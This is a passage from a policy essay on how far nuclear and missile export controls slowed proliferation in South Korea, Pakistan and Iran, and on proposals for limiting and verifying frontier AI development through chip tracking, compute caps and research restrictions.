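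Earlier restrictions may still have contributed. Sales of whole enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply from the mid-1970s, well before suppliers controlled the machine tools needed to build such plants. Hymans lists South Korea's project among those that were abandoned, and the loss of the French reprocessing plant seems to explain that better than bad management does.

Other scholars accept the slowdown but disagree about its causes. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) discusses Hymans's book. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, thinks the book neglects Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled workers. He points out that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone until 1987, yet they achieved little. Iraq's missile, chemical and biological programmes did succeed under the same regime. If Kampani is right, export controls could matter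 more than Hymans allows, because a country with weak industry has to import more of what it needs.

Bad management and denial can also reinforce each other. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), notes that export controls can hinder a centrifuge programme when the country struggles to make the parts itself. A badly run team may wait for smugglers to supply a part that a competent team might have redesigned the machine to do without.

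Michael Chase, another reviewer, infers from Hymans's findings that the United States will usually have ample time for diplomacy. That helps anyone who wants delay, but it weakens the case for using export controls to get it. If a dictator's interference would slow a project by ten years anyway, the controls deserve credit only for any delay beyond that.

### Fewer long-range missile programmes

Aaron Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012), reports a similar decline in missile programmes. In the late 1980s, soon after the MTCR began, about a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles. By 2012 he counted four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017) compares countries' missile arsenals over time, up to May 2017. It concludes that the MTCR slowed the spread of ballistic missiles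 and restricted new missile powers to fairly basic ones.

Missiles that the regime did not seriously restrict provide a rough comparison. About a dozen countries already had Soviet Scuds in 1987, and the MTCR's negotiators had given up on stopping their spread. Scud technology then reached more countries. Barriers to cruise missiles also weakened, and more countries invested in them. The strictly controlled missiles became rarer while the others spread, as one would expect if the controls worked. But short-range and cruise missiles are also cheaper and more useful in regional wars, so they might have spread faster even without the MTCR.

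Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine all gave up long-range missiles. Karp credits a growing norm against missile proliferation, along with the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. He does not think technical barriers were decisive. Several of these countries went on developing space rockets, which use much of the same technology. Cupitt gives export controls more credit in at least one case, the Argentina-based Condor-2 missile programme, which he thinks the costs they imposed helped to end.

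Denial also gave suppliers something to trade. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 after it won access to American technical help for its space rockets. South Korea joined in 2001 after it received assurances that it could build shorter-range missiles and larger space rockets. According to Karp, deals like these were essential to the regime's growth. They are also one of the few ways a supplier regime has influenced what a country builds at home. They worked because these countries wanted the technology and good relations with the West.

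North Korea did not want either enough to stop. Daniel Salisbury observes that it has "taken huge steps forward" in ballistic missiles, despite sanctions that are among the broadest ever imposed and forbid sales of missile technology to it. Karp found that the MTCR had left its members with the most difficult cases, and that people had begun to judge it by whether it could stop Iran and North Korea. A defender could fairly reply that judging it by those two countries ignores the programmes that ended.

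### Did the states that gave up want weapons less?

The states that abandoned their programmes may have wanted the weapons less than the states that continued. If so, comparing the two groups will overstate the effect of denial by including the effect of motive. Researchers call this a selection problem because the states partly chose which group they ended up in.

Suppose that controls have no effect and that a bomb always costs 5. In the first period, five states value it at 10, and all five finish. In the second, two states value it at 10 and three value it at 4. Those three start because they believe it will cost only 3, and they stop when they discover the real cost. The success rate falls from 100 to 40 per cent. If suppliers happened to introduce export controls between the two periods, the controls would appear to have caused the drop.

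There is evidence that interest in nuclear weapons did fall. Gheorghe counts twelve states that, between 1975 and 1980, were seeking nuclear weapons or either had or wanted the ability to build them quickly. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only state still trying to acquire that ability. She thinks many of the twelve would have succeeded without the NSG, but her theory deliberately leaves aside why countries want the bomb. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, for example, bought reactors and laboratory equipment that would help him keep a weapons option open, and Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. Revolutionaries overthrew him in 1989, and the country soon turned to a purely civilian programme. Gheorghe credits the stronger NSG of the 1990s, but a new government with different aims might have made the same choice even if every supplier had still been willing to sell.

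Other accounts also point to weak motives. Montgomery thinks a lack of clear motivation helped keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploratory work, and Brazil and Argentina from going much further. Matthew Fuhrmann, who also reviewed Hymans's book, suggests that Brazil had less need for a bomb as its security improved, and that the American project was so fast partly because the country was fighting a world war. In the discussion by McAllister and colleagues, Hymans replies that he reduced the problem of differing motives by studying only states that had firmly decided to build a bomb. He admits that commitment still varied among them, but argues that greater commitment did not reliably help. For example, Mao's strong interest in the bomb both helped and endangered China's project.

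Selection can also hide cases where export controls worked. Like Kemp's list of centrifuge programmes, Hymans's 17 projects leave out any government that the controls discouraged from starting. Suppliers also tend to apply the strictest controls to the states they think most determined, and those states are the most likely to succeed anyway. Both biases make denial look less effective than it is, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the effect of weak motives.

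Unlike counts, the history of a single programme may show whether a government still wanted the weapon after suppliers refused to help. South Korea apparently did. After it lost the French plant, its scientists ran enrichment experiments in an uninspected laboratory, but soon realised they could not make enough material for a bomb there. Gheorghe reports that the government gave up the effort by 1981, for lack of alternatives. Its interest outlasted the denial by several years, which makes it more likely that the denial mattered.

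## The view that development itself must be limited

After losing the French reprocessing plant, South Korea's nuclear scientists continued their work at home but lacked the means to finish it. The leading AI companies already have chips, and export controls do not limit what they train at home. Some researchers who want to slow frontier AI therefore argue that development itself must be limited, because restricting transfers cannot achieve the same result.

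For example, suppose the leading country will build a dangerous system in 24 months and its nearest rival in 30, and that denying the rival chips would delay its system to month 48. Suppose also that what matters is when the first system appears anywhere. If the leader continues, that happens in month 24 whether or not the rival gets chips. If the leader stops, it happens in month 30 without denial and month 48 with it. Denial therefore delays the first system only if the leader stops, in which case the delay is 18 months.

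The gaps in this example are invented, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough estimates of the real ones in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

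The argument assumes that the first superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would be dangerous whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe this because they think nobody knows how to control such a system, so an American one would be as dangerous as a Chinese one. Someone who mainly fears what a hostile government would do with advanced AI can reject this premise and see value in delaying a rival even if the leader never slows down.

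### Supply in exchange for restraint

Countries can influence development in another country by using trade as a bargaining tool. The NSG already does this on a small scale when its members require buyers to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities as a condition of sale.

Salib (2026) applies the idea to pacing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein and published in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade if it wants a deal under which both countries slow down.

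Unlike denial, a threat works best if nobody has to carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values racing with normal trade at 10, racing with restricted trade at 5, and a mutual pacing deal at 7. China would then take the deal only if threatened with trade restrictions. But if the deal fixed China in second place and was worth only 4, China would race even with restricted trade, so the threat cannot replace acceptable terms.

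In the same example, the threat could fail if Chinese industry learned to replace what it now imports. Racing with restricted trade might then be worth 8 to China, and it would turn down the deal. The threat also does nothing to make the United States keep its side of the deal. For that, China would need its own threat or a way to check what American companies were training.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more permanent exchange called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states whose safeguards a new International AI Agency had certified. Under Belfield's proposed domestic rules, companies would notify their government and assess the risks before a frontier training run, protect their models from theft, report how they use large data centres, and test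 models before release. A state that failed certification could try again later. Belfield bases the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

Belfield thinks chips give suppliers more leverage than nuclear equipment does. Each item on the NSG's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive.

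The agreement would develop in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. In the second phase, they would hold the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that went missing, and audit suppliers at random. In the third, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. One would measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded message, because an answer from a chip smuggled to another continent takes longer to arrive. Another would slow or stop a chip that did not receive regular signed permission to run. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase.

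Belfield admits that the scheme would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that some states would resent it as they resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A more basic limitation for pacing is that, although members could not use their chips for "excessively risky" training runs, a country whose companies passed their risk assessments could go on developing as fast as before. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, at least at first, and separately explores a joint project in which those allies would train frontier models themselves.

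It is also unclear who would withhold chips from the United States if it broke the rules. American companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage. But Belfield attributes their part in today's controls partly to their alliance with Washington, so they may be reluctant to use that leverage.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible methods, notes that shared export controls also appear difficult to protect against a country that joins the agreement and later breaks it. By then the country would have imported the chips, which would keep working unless someone could switch them off remotely.

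### A direct limit on building

Scher and colleagues would make limits on domestic development the main obligation. Their draft agreement, written in November 2025, bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones need none. Further training of existing models has a separate cap of 10^23. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main cap. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

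To enforce the caps, the draft controls chips. Within 120 days, every country would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. Exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. This part of the draft resembles a supplier regime, except that its members would also accept limits on themselves.

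The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Either could also veto decisions of the technical body that would run the system day to day.

The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train them across scattered chips, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

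The caps need the research restrictions because better algorithms would let small clusters do what the caps are meant to prevent. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is of little use for a banned training run. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the same result would take 10^24/3^4 operations after four years, or about 1.2 × 10^22, and the sixteen chips could finish in nine days. Governments could keep lowering the caps, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. A research ban without the caps would fail too, because companies could use known methods with many more chips.

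### What inspectors would have to check

Verification is a problem for chip export controls too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American chip controls depend on someone being able to confirm who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute. The controls do not provide any of these abilities. A limit on development requires most of these abilities and several others.

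| What is limited | Methods that seem usable now | Methods that are immature or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tracking new chips from the few factories that make them; locating very large data centres | Finding small clusters; showing that a government has hidden none |
| Training runs | Inspectors on site; measuring power and network traffic; switching chips off | Secure remote monitoring through the chips themselves; judging what existing models are used for |
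| Research | Interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers, all of which exist in other fields | Code review by AI; lie detection; finding small experiments |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider what is technically possible, leaving politics aside. They expect that inspectors could already control chips in monitored facilities, because they could cut the power as a last resort. They also think governments could track new chips, because so few companies make them. Hidden chips are the main difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, located the facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and about 1.1 million more only to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large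 facilities that left public evidence, so intelligence agencies should do better.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of 1,000 chips may be hard to find and that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They would rely on each government to search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and the police. This could work well against a company hiding chips from its government, but it would do much less against a government hiding them from its partners.

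To deal with a cheating government, the draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own site. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

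Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip, they need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. That helps, but hidden chips might stay useful for longer than they would today, because the agreement would stop better chips from making them obsolete.

Monitoring a known data centre is easier. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent training but allow ordinary use by requiring slower cables. They could also repeat part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Remote methods would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues,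 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would include built-in ceilings on computing, but likewise says that mechanisms of this kind are not ready to deploy. Until they are, inspectors would have to be physically present or the chips would have to be switched off.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. They thought the models available in August 2025 could not yet advance AI research very much. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expected AI systems to do a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask models to do, which involves far more private activity than checking for training.

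Research is the hardest activity to verify. About half the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A ban might still have some effect. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. Inspectors could also interview many of the people with the skills to advance the frontier, since there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

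Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage banned research. Some have long been used in other fields. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Others need more work. For example, an AI could review a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure that all relevant code went through the review and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the system.

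A ban might achieve a good deal even where inspectors detected nothing, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also concerns human researchers, and AI systems that can do research are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

### How the limits would end

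An agreement that lasts until AI is safe needs a way to decide when that is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None sets out conditions under which its purpose is complete and the whole treaty lapses. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

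Finke would raise a cap on training in steps. A fixed expiry date is the easiest rule to apply, but developers who expected the cap to disappear would spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could follow the actual risk more closely, but governments might disagree with its judgement and resent the loss of control. Finke recommends a cap that lasts for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for safe development.

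Any party could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on an outside country that has just acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the data centre was finished. Four months is short for a treaty, as about 72 per cent of a sample of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods.

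Finke assumes that no party can shut down another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is the reputational cost of a violation. Finke thinks this cost matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with others, and is unsure whether they will. The trade threat in Salib and Goldstein's proposal has a similar weakness, because a country that could meet most of its needs with its own AI would have less to fear from losing trade or trust.

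Other designs would make cheating or withdrawal harder. Each party could hold a key to the others' hardware, so that none could start a large training run alone, but the chip features this requires do not yet exist in reliable form. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit annual chip production, and would require its approval for sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members. A country that left the agreement would then start with fewer chips and less capacity to make more.

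### Treaty or political commitment

Many of these measures could rest on a political commitment rather than a treaty. Under the first three phases of the Secure Chips Agreement, governments would regulate their own chipmakers and exporters, as members of supplier regimes already do through national law. Two governments could also announce the same cap on training, enforce it at home through licensing, and report large training runs to each other. Each could watch the other's data centres by satellite without permission, although the draft agreement also forbids them to hide from such monitoring. The trade threat needs no treaty either, but the deal it is supposed to produce might require one.

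Other measures depend on rights that a government could not easily take back. Without a treaty, a country can invite foreign inspectors into its data centres, but it can also send them home when they become inconvenient. It could likewise stop accepting the decisions of a joint council that can pause training runs and change the caps. The clearest case is the draft's clause allowing parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. The other parties agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. No government is likely to rely on an informal promise to that effect, and even a treaty would not bind a country that had never joined.

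Legal form also affects how easily a state can leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can generally withdraw only as the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties, and an unforeseen change of circumstances justifies withdrawal only in narrow conditions. Political commitments have no such default rules. If Finke is right about reputation, though, a treaty mainly makes a broken promise clearer and more damaging to the state's reputation. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

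### Intrusion and the leader's advantage

Objections to intrusive inspection have obstructed arms control before. The Soviet Union's held up agreements during the Cold War, and the first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspection. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears about their training methods and model weights, as would governments about their military data centres.

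Proponents reply that inspectors can learn enough without seeing everything. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training facility, and at more sensitive sites they could rely less on physical access and more on automated monitoring. These limits would reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at the more sensitive sites.

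The objection also applies domestically, because governments would track researchers and ban lines of inquiry. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse these powers, but answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater danger to freedom. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near but weak otherwise.

The United States' reluctance to give up its lead may be harder to overcome. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues say their agreement would cede the American lead. They think the sacrifice is worthwhile because a country would not benefit from winning a race to build something uncontrollable. They also acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

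The United States and China also want opposite things from the terms. The draft would let companies keep running their existing models, so the United States would probably keep some of its lead for as long as the cap lasted. This makes the agreement easier for Washington to accept, but it comes close to the permanent second place that Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse. Terms that let China catch up would be easier for China to accept and harder for Washington.

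In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged in September that Trump and Xi were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI but might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. Scher and colleagues would also start modestly, with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add limits as political support grew. But they warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find.

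## How far denial held back Pakistan and Iran

Limits on domestic development are hard to negotiate, so governments have usually relied on denial, even against states that badly wanted a weapon. For decades, suppliers refused nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan and Iran, two of the best-known cases, but both continued their programmes. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Iran has never tested one, but by June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for nine or ten bombs if enriched a little further.

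Pakistan and Iran are not typical. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Spector (2018) lists both among the MTCR's most serious setbacks, but also finds that the great majority of states have no missiles above the regime's main threshold. The two histories therefore show only how denial affects a determined government.

### Pakistan's bomb

In January 1972, a few weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided to seek a nuclear bomb. His scientists first planned to use plutonium. A French company, SGN, agreed to build a plant at Chashma that would extract it from used reactor fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials pressed France and Pakistan to cancel the deal, and France withdrew in 1978. By then SGN had handed over much of the design. France had proposed similar plants to South Korea and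 Taiwan, according to McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*.

South Korea and Pakistan both lost their French plants, but only Pakistan had a good alternative. A. Q. Khan had come home from the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs, and he knew which companies made the parts. Pakistan set up his laboratory at Kahuta in 1976, two years before France withdrew, so the French decision cannot have caused the turn to enrichment, although it left enrichment as the quickest way to a bomb.

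Khan's buyers found most of what they needed in Europe. McGoldrick notes that most NSG members did not yet control dual-use exports. A Dutch company sold Pakistan more than 6,000 tubes of very strong steel for centrifuge rotors. In 1978 Britain stopped exports of inverters, which regulate the speed of centrifuge motors, but Pakistan had already received some and then ordered components through Canada to make its own. Kahuta was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s, and China reportedly supplied a bomb design it had already tested.

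The plutonium route took much longer. Pakistan's only power reactor, at Karachi, was under IAEA safeguards, so the military could not openly use the reactor's spent fuel. Canada, which had built the reactor, cut off fuel and spare parts in 1976, and within about four years Pakistan was making its own fuel. To make plutonium for weapons, Pakistan built a separate, uninspected reactor at Khushab, which started up in 1998. American officials suspected that some of the Khushab reactor's heavy water came from China. Pakistan had added three more reactors at Khushab by about 2015.

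| Date | Pakistan's nuclear programme | Pakistan's missile programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Bhutto decides to seek a bomb | |
| 1976 | Kahuta laboratory opens; Canada cuts off reactor fuel | |
| 1978 | France withdraws from the reprocessing plant | |
| Mid-1980s | Kahuta produces highly enriched uranium | |
| 1989 | | First tests of short-range Hatf missiles |
| 1993 | | North Korea reportedly provides plans for its Nodong missile |
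| 1998 | First Khushab reactor starts; nuclear tests in May | Test of the Ghauri, a version of the Nodong, in April |
| 1999 | | Test of the solid-fuelled Shaheen-I |
| 2015 | Four reactors at Khushab by about this date | Test of the Shaheen-III, with a range of 2,750 km |
| 2024 | | US sanctions on the state missile developer in December |

France's withdrawal set back the plutonium route by at most the twenty years that passed before the first Khushab reactor started, and probably by much less. The French plant would have been under safeguards, and Pakistan would still have needed an uninspected reactor to supply it with spent fuel. Pakistan was also prioritising enrichment.

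The weapons programme as a whole seems to have lost much less time. Kahuta took about nine years, which is how long Union Carbide had estimated in a 1964 study that a country with little industry would need if it had foreign help and know-how. Tools had improved since 1964, so Pakistan might have been quicker with free access to suppliers.

### Pakistan's missiles

Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send Pakistan its M-11 and M-9 missiles as a success of diplomacy based on the MTCR's standards. But later in the decade, American intelligence agencies concluded that Pakistan had M-11s. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China promised to stop missile exports, but Spector also notes that Chinese firms kept supplying missile-related technology to Pakistan and Iran.

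North Korea was a less hesitant seller. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) cites unnamed officials from three countries who said that North Korea gave Pakistan plans for the Nodong missile as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version, the Ghauri, in April 1998. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and that same year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and parts as payment, using technology that suppliers had tried to deny Pakistan.

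Braun and Chyba called such networks "proliferation rings". They warned that, unless someone stopped these rings, developing countries would build their own manufacturing bases, trade with one another for whatever they lacked, and make export controls irrelevant.

Pakistan's missile programme has not become independent of foreign suppliers. Domestic work contributed more to its solid-fuelled Shaheen missiles than to the Ghauri, but in 2023 and 2024 the United States sanctioned several Chinese companies and one in Belarus for helping the programme. They had supplied equipment including chassis for launch vehicles and a machine for winding rocket-motor casings. In December 2024 the United States also sanctioned the National Development Complex, the state body that develops the Shaheen missiles, and three companies in Karachi. Jon Finer, then the US deputy national security adviser, said the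 next day that Pakistan could eventually build missiles able to reach the United States.

The December sanctions froze any American assets the four organisations held and barred Americans from doing business with them. A state missile developer loses little directly from such measures, so the sanctions would have to work mainly by deterring foreign suppliers. Pakistan called the sanctions biased and continued its missile programme. The US Commerce Department added more Pakistani companies to its export blacklist in March 2025. That August, three months after a brief conflict with India, Pakistan announced a new army rocket force. Large missiles take years to develop, so it is too early to tell whether the sanctions have delayed anything.

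### Iran's centrifuges

Iran began centrifuge research in 1985 and bought drawings and sample parts from Khan's network in 1987. A second purchase in the mid-1990s included parts for about 500 centrifuges and drawings of a more advanced model. In April 2006, 19 years after the first purchase, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium in a cascade, or linked group, of 164 centrifuges.

Iran's progress was extremely slow, even considering that the two-year average in Kemp's study covers only the time to a working design. Iran was also at war until 1988, and it suspended enrichment for about two years from late 2003 under European pressure. Even allowing for this, a long delay remains. Denial explains some of it, because Iran had to buy through middlemen and test parts of uncertain quality. Weak management and low priority probably explain some too, but nobody has convincingly separated the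 effects of these causes.

Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, was a copy of a Pakistani design. The more advanced Pakistani model had a rotor made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that suppliers controlled. Iranian engineers could not make the steel rotors under these controls, so they redesigned the machine to use carbon fibre. The resulting IR-2m enriches uranium several times faster than the IR-1. But good carbon fibre was also export-controlled, so Iran still had an import problem, though an easier one to solve.

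Some other parts still came from abroad. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) includes a photograph of pressure sensors from the American company MKS inside Iran's centrifuge plant. It concludes that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued nuclear weapons over fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies". This is a useful corrective to Kemp, but a state that depends on foreign parts can still be hard to stop if it keeps getting them.

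By 2022 Iran was using a still more advanced centrifuge, the IR-6, at its underground plant at Fordow. It had started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. The programme had begun with foreign designs, but by then Iranian engineers could build and improve centrifuges without Khan's network, which had collapsed in 2004.

### Iran's missiles

Iran's missile programme began with purchases. Iran received its first eight Scud-B missiles from Libya in December 1984, during its war with Iraq, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Milestones* (2026). In 1987 it reportedly received about 100 more from North Korea, after allegedly agreeing to finance longer-range North Korean missiles in exchange for technology. It opened its first production line for the Shahab-1, a version of the Scud-B, in 1993 or 1994.

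Isby's *Barriers to Proliferation And Pathways to Transfer* cites a 1991 study for the CIA which found that a developing country would need ten years to develop a short-range ballistic missile alone and six with outside help. If those figures are right, complete denial delays such a programme by about four years. Iran, which had plenty of outside help, took about nine years from the Libyan delivery and six or seven from the North Korean one. That makes it about three years slow if counted from the first delivery, or roughly on schedule if counted from the second.

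Iran first tested the medium-range Shahab-3 in July 1998, three months after Pakistan tested the Ghauri. Both missiles are versions of North Korea's Nodong. The two countries had different industries, suppliers and sanctions, so the closeness of the tests suggests that North Korea's willingness to sell mattered more than anything either country could do at home. Iran also reportedly bought 12 Nodong engines in 1999 and flew a Shahab-3 with a North Korean engine in February 2000.

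Iran's solid-fuelled missiles were a bigger domestic achievement. It flew the short-range Fateh-110 in 2001 and the two-stage Sejil, with a range of nearly 2,000 kilometres, in 2008. According to the Arms Control Association, high oil prices helped pay for extensive facilities to build and test missiles, and Iran intended its own engineers to eventually replace foreign specialists.

| Date | Iran's nuclear programme | Iran's missile programme |
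|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | Centrifuge research begins; Khan's network sells drawings | Scuds arrive from Libya and North Korea |
| 1993–1996 | Second purchase from Khan's network | First Shahab-1 production line |
| 1998 | | First test of the Shahab-3 |
| 2001 | | First successful flight of the Fateh-110 |
| 2006 | Enrichment in a cascade of 164 machines | First UN sanctions on missile supplies |
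| 2008 | | Test of the Sejil |
| 2010 | Enrichment to 20 per cent; computer sabotage at Natanz | UN Security Council tells Iran to stop launches |
| 2021 | Enrichment to 60 per cent | |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb the enrichment plants | Israel bombs missile factories |
| February–April 2026 | Further strikes | Much heavier strikes on missile factories |
| November 2026 | Inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites | Output of up to 50 missiles a month |

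The Security Council also tried to limit what Iran did at home. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 banned not only supplies but any Iranian activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. Iran had not agreed to this, and the ban on domestic work restrained it no better than the denial of supplies had. It tested a Sejil that October and several other missiles the following February. In 2015, alongside the nuclear deal, the council replaced the ban with language that only "calls upon" Iran to refrain.

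### Home-made or bought abroad

Iran and Pakistan both describe their missiles as their own. Isby observed in the late 1990s that nobody had published how much of a North Korean Scud came from domestic sources, let alone how much of an Iranian missile did. He thought neither was likely to be entirely domestic, given each country's industrial base.

Announcements of self-sufficiency are poor evidence of it. In January 2000 Iran opened production lines that it said would make it self-sufficient in three ingredients of solid rocket fuel, including aluminium powder. But in September 2010 Singapore seized 18 tons of aluminium powder on its way to Iran, enough for about 100 tons of propellant. Iran also opened a carbon-fibre line in 2011, but in May 2025 the US Treasury was still sanctioning Chinese suppliers to Iran's effort to make carbon fibre. The Iranian lines may have worked but been too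 small, or their output may not have been good enough.

Machine tools are even harder to classify. The few Iranian companies that make computer-controlled ones advertise the use of controllers from Siemens of Germany or Fanuc of Japan, according to CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* (June 2026). Chinese toolmakers use the same controllers. Iran can therefore cut a missile part in its own factory, on an Iranian or Chinese machine, and still depend on a component from a member of the MTCR.

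| Programme | What suppliers denied | What the country replaced | What stayed foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, nuclear | Reprocessing plant, reactor fuel, some centrifuge parts | Reactor fuel, plutonium reactors, centrifuges | The original centrifuge design and, reportedly, a bomb design |
| Pakistan, missiles | Complete missiles and production equipment | Solid-fuelled missiles | Launcher chassis and some production equipment |
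| Iran, nuclear | Centrifuges, maraging steel, carbon fibre | Several generations of centrifuge | The original designs and some sensors |
| Iran, missiles | Complete missiles, propellant ingredients, guidance parts, machine tools | Missile assembly, many engines and motors | Some propellant ingredients, carbon fibre, sensors and machine controllers |

Most foreign purchases went through intermediaries. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) describes a typical chain in which a distributor sells to a front company in a place such as Hong Kong or Turkey, which ships the goods through another country with false papers. The manufacturer may never know the real buyer. Law enforcement is often very slow. In 2023, American prosecutors unsealed charges over a high-speed camera that an Iranian network had sought between 2005 and 2009.

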